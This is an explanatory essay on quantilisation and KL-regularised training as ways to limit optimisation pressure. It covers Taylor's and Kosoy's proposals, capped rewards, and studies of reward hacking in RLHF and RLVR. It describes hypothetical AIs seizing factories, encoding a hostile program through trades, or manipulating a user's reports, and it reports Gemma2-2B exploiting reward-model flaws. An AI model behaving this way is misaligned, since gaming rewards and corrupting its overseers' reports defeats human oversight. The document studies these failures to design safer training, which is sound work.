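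The agent therefore makes such a pair 1/(0.5 × 0.01) = 200 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. This factor grows without limit as the first number approaches 0.5. So if two agents have the same target and base distribution, one can have a guarantee with a factor of 8 while the other has no bound.

The step-by-step agent goes wrong because it treats 0.51 and 0.99 as equally good first numbers. A trusted person who starts with 0.51 reaches the target 1 per cent of the time, while one who starts with 0.99 reaches it 49 per cent of the time. To match the quantiliser, the agent has to weight each first number by the probability that a trusted person who starts with it reaches the target, which drawing whole pairs does automatically.

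### Harm in the pattern

Taylor also considered assuming that hidden costs are additive, meaning that the total cost is the sum of a separate cost for each decision. Quantilising each decision then multiplies each of these costs, and therefore their total, by at most 1/q, however many decisions there are. The stamp collector that tries again after each failure fits this pattern. It makes 1.3 attempts on average and seizes the factories an average of 0.065 times, five times as often as a trusted person who made as many attempts.

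But the assumption can hide a serious danger, as Taylor shows with a stock-trading AI. Every minute, the AI buys or sells one share of Google, and the base distribution gives each choice a probability of one half. Another computer records a 0 for every purchase and a 1 for every sale, and after a million trades it runs the resulting sequence as a program. If the sequence encodes a hostile AI, the computer will start it.

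No single trade does any harm, and no choice can become more than twice as likely as it is under the base distribution. Under the additive assumption, the AI's expected harm is therefore at most twice that of a random trader. But a random trader would produce a particular sequence of a million trades with probability 1 in 2^1,000,000, while an AI optimising for that sequence could produce it every time.

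Taylor doesn't think quantilising each trade separately would lead to this outcome, because a score based on each minute's profit gives the AI no reason to spell out the program. The example shows that an agent can satisfy the additive version of the bound and still be extremely dangerous. Taylor left open whether some condition in between could allow ordinary repeated quantilisation but rule out the trader that writes a program.

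### Drawing once and sticking with it

An agent can keep the factors from multiplying by making a single random choice that settles the whole sequence. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes such an agent in an environment where some states are corrupt, meaning that their observed reward differs from their true reward. The agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold, and stays there.

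Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If at most 0.1 per cent of the states are corrupt, and the threshold is chosen well, the agent loses at most about 0.06 reward per step on average compared with one that knows the true rewards. Under similar conditions, an agent that maximises the observed reward can lose almost everything. The guarantee requires that high rewards are common (for example, at least a tenth of the states have a reward above 0.9) and that the agent can stay in any state it chooses.

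Whether a single draw is safer than repeated ones depends on the kind of harm. Suppose 1 per cent of the acceptable states are corrupt. An agent that draws a new state at every step spends 1 per cent of its time in corrupt states on average, the same as one that draws once and stays there. If harm is proportional to that time, the expected harm is the same for both. But over 100 steps, the agent that keeps redrawing has a 63 per cent chance of visiting a corrupt state at least once, compared with 1 per cent for the agent that draws once. If one visit is enough to cause irreversible damage, drawing once is much safer.

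In most environments an agent can't stay in one state and keep collecting a high reward, so it has to choose a policy. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* explains why extending quantilisation to policies, by drawing at random from those with high rewards, usually gives no good guarantee. Many of these policies may lead to the same corrupt state. If 99 out of 100 do, the agent ends up there 99 per cent of the time.

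The proposed solution matches each candidate policy with its own non-overlapping set of states, from which that policy earns its reward. The agent draws a state at random from all the sets and follows the policy matched to it, so 99 routes to the same corrupt state no longer count 99 times. The definition is meant only for theoretical use, because the agent would have to evaluate every policy and then solve a very hard matching problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization* likewise describes quantilisers in general as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

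Carey's experiments use a more practical version, which treats a whole policy as one action and scores it by its total reward over an episode. The number of routes to a bad state then matters less, because each route is weighted by how often people take it. But people have to demonstrate the whole task, and may do so only a few hundred times.

### Kosoy's quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, combined quantilisation with planning over many steps in a method she calls quantilal control. The setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which the current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. The agent knows these probabilities and the reward for each state. It also has a reference policy, such as a person's usual behaviour, in place of the base distribution.

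The hidden cost becomes an unknown penalty for each state. The penalty can't be negative, and it averages at most 1 under the reference policy. The agent looks for the policy with the best guaranteed average of

reward − η × penalty,

where η sets how seriously it takes the penalty. One can think of this as a game against an opponent who chooses the penalties after seeing the agent's policy.

The opponent's best move is to put the whole penalty on the state whose share of the agent's time has grown by the largest factor compared with the reference policy. If a person spends 1 per cent of their time in some state, the penalty there can be as high as 100 without breaking the limit on the average. The agent therefore maximises

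average reward − η × (largest growth factor of any state).

For a single decision, this is the trade-off behind Carey's guarantee, where the designer subtracted k/q from the average score. Here η corresponds to k, and the largest growth factor to 1/q.

Suppose a collector gets a reward of 90 on each day it trades and 100 on each day it occupies a factory, and can divide its time as it likes. A trusted person spends 1 per cent of days in the factory. Each extra percentage point of time the collector spends there adds 0.1 to its average reward and raises the growth factor by 1, which incurs a penalty of η. The collector therefore spends as much time in the factory as the person does if η is above 0.1, and all its time there if η is below 0.1.

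If an agent could divide its time between states however it liked, quantilal control would be ordinary quantilisation applied to the states. In a real environment it usually can't, because it has to travel from one state to another. This makes the problem harder, but Kosoy shows that under the usual kind of discounting, in which each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, the agent doesn't need to remember its past. The best policy can be stationary, which means it gives the same probabilities of actions whenever the agent is in the same state.

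A quantilal policy doesn't need memory, because the guarantee depends only on how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. A policy with memory might choose different actions on different visits to a state, but a policy that randomises among those actions with the same suitable weights on every visit spends the same share of time in each state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, a quantilal policy generally has to make some choices at random.

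The agent can also calculate such a policy efficiently. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) does this with a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear formulas that can be solved quickly. The unknowns are the share of time the agent spends in each state taking each action, and the value it can guarantee. The shares must be non-negative, add up to 1 and fit the way actions lead from state to state. They must be zero for states that the reference policy never visits. For every other state, the guaranteed value can't exceed what the agent would get if the opponent put the whole penalty there.

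After solving the program, the agent calculates the probability of taking each action in a state by dividing that action's share by the state's total. The running time is polynomial (it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), so in this respect quantilising is no harder than ordinary planning.

The penalty still has to be additive over time, so the stock trader remains a problem. If the state included the whole record of trades, a dangerous record would be a state that the reference policy almost never reaches, but there would be too many states even for an algorithm that scales efficiently with their number. There are 1,024 possible records after ten trades, and after a million trades the number of possible records has more than 300,000 digits.

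### Short stretches with a person in between

Kosoy has also defended quantilising repeatedly over short periods, in a design for an AI that helps a user with a difficult task. The user regularly reports how likely they think they are to succeed or fail, and by when, if they continue alone. For each period, the AI quantilises over what the user might do, ranking the options by the chance of success that the user will report at the end of the period.

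The main danger is that an option could raise the reported chance by corrupting the report, for example by manipulating or drugging the user. Kosoy counts any such corruption as failure. If the user accurately reports a 0.1 per cent chance of failing within the next day, the chance that their own behaviour leads to corruption in that time is at most 0.1 per cent. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 raises this upper bound to 1 per cent.

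The stretches have to be short because people want help with tasks at which they would probably fail. If a user thinks they will eventually fail with probability 0.9, the same calculation for the whole task gives a limit of 9, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. But such a user may still be confident of not failing today.

The main objection to repeated quantilisation comes from a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. Quantilisation seems safe when it produces a slightly lucky imitation of a human, but repeating it may optimise too strongly. The result could be an unaligned intelligence that picks human-like behaviours because they serve its purposes. For example, an AI that wanted to turn off the stars could choose, at each step, whichever ordinary action brought that goal a little closer.

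Kosoy replies that the AI in her design ranks short stretches by the user's evaluation at the end of each one, not by how well they serve a long-term goal of its own. A plan to turn off the stars therefore ranks no higher unless the user's evaluations improve along the way. The same comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* acknowledges that this avoids the problem of repetition. A critic who had raised the example of the stars also accepted the correction, but noted that the design relies heavily on the user's estimates.

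The risk of corruption still accumulates. If each of 100 daily stretches carries the full 1 per cent risk, the chance of corruption at some point is about 63 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for a user who works alone with a 0.1 per cent risk each day. The first figure is less than ten times the second, but only if every new report accurately reflects the current danger, including any created by earlier stretches. A user who doesn't know about the computer that records the trades would keep reporting that all is well until that computer ran the program.

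## Training with a capped reward and a penalty for leaving the base distribution

A quantiliser that draws plans until one is acceptable may need many draws per decision. A developer could instead train an agent so that its first draw comes from roughly the right distribution. Language model developers do something similar in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model to predict which texts people prefer, then train the language model to write texts that the reward model scores highly. A penalty discourages the language model from moving far from its base policy, usually its behaviour before this stage of training.

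### The penalised objective

Let π(a) be the probability that the trained agent chooses plan a, and P₀(a) the plan's probability under the base policy. For a language model, a plan is a whole text that it might write. The training objective is

average score − β × KL(π ‖ P₀),

where β is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(π ‖ P₀) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a)/P₀(a)).

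The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For example, a quantiliser with q = 0.20 and no boundary plan makes every plan in its pool five times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so its divergence is ln 5, or about 1.61.

The best policy for this objective multiplies each plan's base probability by an exponential function of its score s(a):

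π*(a) = P₀(a) × exp(s(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of this well-known result. Rearranging the formula gives s(a) = β ln Z + β ln(π*(a)/P₀(a)). Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is largest when π equals π*.

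Without a cap, the penalty does little to restrain the stamp collector. With β = 10, seizing the factories (plan E) scores so high that the agent does it practically every time. To keep the probability of a seizure down to 5 per cent, β would have to be about 605,000. The differences between the other four plans would then be negligible, so the agent would choose among them almost exactly as the trusted person does.

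### What a cap adds

Suppose that M is the highest score and that the plans sharing it have a total base probability of q. These plans alone contribute q × exp(M/β) to Z, so Z is at least that large. No plan scores more than M, so

π*(a) ≤ P₀(a) × exp(M/β) / (q × exp(M/β)) = P₀(a)/q.

This is the quantiliser's cost bound, and it holds for every value of β. The same argument works without a cap, but q is then usually the base probability of a single plan, which could be one in a billion. With a cap, more plans share the top score, which raises q and tightens the bound.

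A plan that scores g below the top has its weight multiplied by exp(−g/β), which falls to 0 as β does. In the limit, only the top-scoring plans remain, in their base proportions, so the agent becomes the quantiliser with the implied q. Dymetman proves this limit for any bounded reward that reaches its maximum on some output.

When β is positive, the agent generally isn't a quantiliser, because every plan in the base distribution keeps some probability. With expected utility capped at 100 and β = 10, no plan becomes more than 3.2 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. A quantiliser with the same bound (q ≈ 0.31) would never make the small purchase (plan A), but the trained agent makes it about 1 per cent of the time.

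### Where to put the cap

The next table gives the best policy for both caps at two values of β.

| Score | β | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(E[U], 100) | 10 | 0.011 | 0.352 | 0.478 | 0.127 | 0.032 |
| min(E[U], 100) | 1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| E[min(U, 100)] | 10 | 0.016 | 0.514 | 0.424 | 0.000 | 0.046 |
| E[min(U, 100)] | 1 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.898 |

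At β = 10, the two agents are about equally likely to seize the factories. At β = 1, the agent with capped expected utility is nearly the same as the quantiliser with q = 0.20. The agent with capped utility seizes the factories 90 per cent of the time because seizing them is the only action with the top score.

Even so, the penalty helps the agent with capped utility. A trusted person would choose the nearly certain sixth plan once in a billion decisions, and with β = 1 the agent chooses it only about once in ten million. The agent prefers this plan to seizing the factories only if β is below about 0.006.

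The two caps agree when the reward is a fixed function of the output, as when a reward model scores a text. They can differ when the reward also depends on chance, as when an AI agent places an order that may not arrive. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the best policy then scores an action by the average value of what follows, and changes the probabilities of actions but not those of chance events. If a developer caps the reward at the end of each episode, that average is E[min(U, c)]. This is the simplest way to cap the reward, and it produces the agent in the last two rows of the table. To cap expected utility instead, the developer would first have to estimate each plan's average utility.

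Kolb's research proposal, *Scalable Soft Optimization*, connects capping directly with quantilisation. It would replace an episode's total reward r with ln σ(r − t), where t is a threshold and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The new reward acts as a smooth cap because it is close to r − t far below the threshold and levels off at 0 above it. As the logistic curve becomes steeper, the target distribution approaches the base distribution restricted to episodes with a reward of at least t.

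Kolb notes that this matches quantilisation only if the agent fully controls the episode. Suppose the stamp collector chooses each plan as often as it occurs among the episodes in which the trusted person got at least 100 stamps. It then places the ordinary order 64 per cent of the time, places the larger order 34 per cent of the time, and seizes the factories 2.4 per cent of the time. It succeeds only 92 per cent of the time, even though every episode it copied was a success, because some of those successes depended on luck that it can't reproduce.

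### Capping the whole policy's average

A third possibility is to cap the average score of the whole policy, so that the objective becomes

min(average score, c) − β × KL(π ‖ P₀).

With the original five plans and a cap of 100, this agent would choose each plan as often as the trusted person does. The trusted person already averages about 10,067 stamps, almost all from the rare factory seizures, so the first term is at its maximum and any change would only add a penalty. The agent would therefore seize the factories 1 per cent of the time and get fewer than 100 stamps 58 per cent of the time.

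If the trusted person never seized the factories, their average would be about 78 stamps. For any β below about 81, the agent would then raise its average to exactly 100 with the least possible divergence. It would do this mainly by taking the lottery gamble (plan D) about 16 per cent of the time instead of 4, while still making the small purchase 32 per cent of the time. It would get at least 100 stamps in fewer than half of its decisions. This cap applies to an average over both plans and outcomes, so a jackpot from one plan can make up for poor results from the others.

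### When errors in the reward are enormous

The penalty limits an average, so it can stay small even if the agent makes a rare plan vastly more likely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how badly this can turn out when the reward is the true value of an output plus a heavy-tailed error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, so extreme errors are less rare than one might expect.

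Suppose that under the base policy the probability of a reward above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. The chance of a reward above 1,000 is then one in a billion. Raising it to 1 in 100 adds roughly 10 to the average reward and produces a divergence of about 0.15. Raising the chance of a reward above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 1 in 100,000 instead also adds roughly 10 or more, but produces a divergence of only about 0.0003. By going further into the tail, the agent can get any average reward for almost no penalty. It nearly always behaves as before, so the average true value hardly improves. But the second policy makes the extreme outputs ten trillion times as likely, which a quantiliser with any reasonable q could not do.

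Kwa and colleagues point out that if the reward is bounded, the agent can't raise its average reward much by shifting only a tiny amount of probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 100, for example, it has to shift at least a tenth of its probability to raise the average by 10. But they warn that capping the whole policy's average reward doesn't solve the problem. If the objective is a bounded function of the average reward, minus a divergence penalty, the agent can nearly reach the bound with a tiny chance of an enormous error in the reward. It then has no reason to diverge further to improve its other outputs.

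Kwa and colleagues also studied the satisficer that draws from the base distribution, which takes only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold, in proportion to their base probabilities. If the errors in the reward are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value falls back to the base policy's as the threshold rises, because the few outputs that remain have large errors rather than high true value. Quantilisation with a very small q therefore loses its benefit too, although its cost bound still holds.

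They tested two open reward models for such tails. One, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 short texts from the language model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly like a bell curve, which has a light tail. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. If a policy wrote the best of these strings 1 per cent of the time, its divergence would be 13.35, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. With the same divergence, a quantiliser could draw from the best 1 in 630,000 of the base model's texts. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed scores don't guarantee harmless errors, since errors can depend on the true value.

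Bounding the reward can make it less accurate. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits and losses are heavy-tailed. If the developer clips the reward, the agent has no incentive to take the largest gains and losses into account.

### Bounded rewards in language-model training

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested whether bounding the reward helps in practice. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on about 33,000 examples with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With the unmodified reward, Gemma2-2B exploited flaws in the reward model, and its reward kept rising while a separate judge, the language model DeepSeek-V3, preferred its answers less and less often. Replacing the reward r with min(r, 5) substantially reduced this problem, and so did raising the penalty weight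 β from 0.01 to 0.1.

They then compared several ways of changing the reward. Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses σ(r − r₀), where r₀ is the reward of an answer from the base model. The result lies between 0 and 1 and is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer. The next table gives results for some of the methods after one pass through the training data. The win rate is the share of comparisons with the base model's answers that the trained model won, adjusted for length. MT-Bench is a conversation test that DeepSeek-V3 grades.

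| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Unmodified | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid, with the threshold at the base model's 85th percentile | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping failed completely. A likely reason is that the limits moved with the running average. As the model found ways to raise its reward, the upper limit rose too, so the reward was never capped at a fixed level.

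The log-sigmoid reward has the same form as the smooth cap that Kolb proposes, with a threshold that would give a quantiliser with q = 0.15 if the cap were hard. But a smooth cap never becomes completely flat, and the main experiments used a β of only 0.005. The formula for the best policy divides differences in reward by β, which multiplies them by 200, so even slight slopes matter. Under PAR, relative to an answer with the maximum reward, an answer 2 points above the reference has a weight of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, one 5 points above has a weight of 0.26, and one 8 points above has a weight of 0.94. The curve is therefore effectively flat only from about 5 points upwards, and this level rises as β falls. As β approaches zero, a smooth cap gives a maximiser if one answer has the highest reward, whereas a hard cap gives a quantiliser.

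The comparison also can't show how much of the benefit comes from the bound itself, because PAR and the rescaling method both squeeze the rewards into a narrow range, which can act like a larger β. Dividing all rewards by ten, for example, has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by ten. The test with a ceiling of 5 isolates the effect of the bound better because it leaves rewards below 5 unchanged.

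Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to its effect on the critic, a network that predicts future rewards during training and becomes unstable when rewards are very large. This effect is unrelated to quantilisation, and it would explain why PAR helped less with GRPO, an algorithm that has no critic. Under PPO, PAR kept Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B stable, whereas the unmodified reward made their win rates collapse. Qwen3-4B-Base didn't collapse with either reward. PAR did little to improve the best result at any point in training. Its main advantage was that the model stayed good for longer, so the developer didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

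### Right-or-wrong rewards

Mathematical proofs and computer programs can often be checked automatically. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model usually gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so all correct answers tie for the top score, as they would under a hard cap. The implied q is the base model's success rate. If that rate is p, the best policy succeeds with probability

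p × exp(1/β) / (p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p).

A model that starts with a 10 per cent success rate reaches 90 per cent when β is about 0.23, and one that starts at 50 per cent reaches it when β is about 0.45. As β falls to 0, the best policy becomes the base model restricted to correct answers, which is the quantiliser with q = p. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) derives the same limit with a teacher model in place of the base model. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that if the base model never succeeds, the best policy is the base model itself. Any policy with some chance of success would then incur an infinite penalty.

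Setting β to exactly 0 is different from letting it approach 0, because without a penalty, a model that repeats one memorised correct answer scores as well as a model that keeps the full variety of correct answers. A satisficer has the same tie-breaking problem. Dymetman notes that some recent work recommends dropping the penalty, which also removes the rule that breaks the tie.

Developers sometimes replace the base policy with the current model during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, if each round reaches the best policy, k rounds of this give the same result as one round with β/k. With a fixed cap, the bound of 1/q relative to the original base policy still holds, because it holds for every β. Repeatedly training on the top 5 per cent has no such limit, because the threshold rises in every round.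 In experiments, however, replacing the base policy gave a significantly higher true reward than lowering β, so the equivalence doesn't fully describe what training does.

### What training does instead

The formula assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one. Dymetman gives an example of what can happen when the first assumption fails. A model writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The base model writes a correct sequence about 35 per cent of the time. In the trained model, the choice of last symbol can depend only on the middle one, so the model can't reproduce the base model's distribution over the nine correct sequences. It puts 97 per cent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 when β = 0.2, and 99.6 per cent on 000 alone when β = 0.01.

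This breaks the cost bound. A quantiliser with q = 0.35 could make no sequence more than about 2.9 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, but the figures in the example imply that 000 became at least five times as likely. An unrestricted model also collapsed when Dymetman trained it directly with a small β, even though it could represent the right distribution. Starting from a solution found with a larger β reduced the collapse substantially.

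Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, found a similar loss of variety in a real language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on about 10,000 theorems in Lean, a programming language with automatic proof checking, and tested it on 200 others. After training with GRPO and no penalty, the model was much more likely than the base model to prove a theorem in one attempt. But when both had 16 attempts per theorem, the base model was more likely to prove it at least once. On one theorem, all 16 sampled proofs from the GRPO model were identical.

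With a penalty of β = 0.1, GRPO improved the single-attempt success rate without much affecting the share of theorems solved in 256 attempts. Much of the collapse in this experiment therefore occurred with no penalty, when the objective has no unique best policy. But the penalised model also fell short of the formula, under which training with β = 0.1 should raise a base success rate of 1 per cent on a theorem to more than 99 per cent. It improved on fewer theorems than the unpenalised model. Part of the gap may be a failure to generalise, since the formula describes the training problems and the test used new ones.

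Kruszewski and colleagues also trained models to match the filtered base model directly, using distance measures that penalise omitting correct answers more heavily. One of these models proved more theorems in 256 attempts than any model trained with the other methods, but it was less reliable in a single attempt than the models trained for accuracy alone.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found losses of this kind more widely. In the benchmark totals it examined, more questions lost a verified correct answer after training than gained one, for a given number of attempts. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs favours solutions close to the base model, as the theory would suggest. The two findings are compatible because *RL's Razor* compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which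 trains a model on given answers and can move it much further from its base. A model can stay closer to its base than that and still lose many of its correct answers.

Limited sampling is another possible cause. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that training uses only a finite number of attempts at each problem and tends to reinforce the correct ones. Suppose the base model can give 100 different correct answers to a problem, each with probability 0.001. A batch of 16 attempts contains 1.6 correct answers on average, so training reinforces only one or two of the 100. Those answers are then more likely to appear in the next batch.

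If this continues until the model always gives the same answer, that answer is 1,000 times as likely as under the base model. The quantiliser with q = 0.10 would have made it only ten times as likely. The checker marks every answer from both models as correct, so their success rates are the same. To detect the difference, a developer can divide a sampled answer's probability under the trained model by its probability under the base model and compare the result with 1/q. But this check will probably miss an answer that has become far more likely and is still too rare to appear in the sample.
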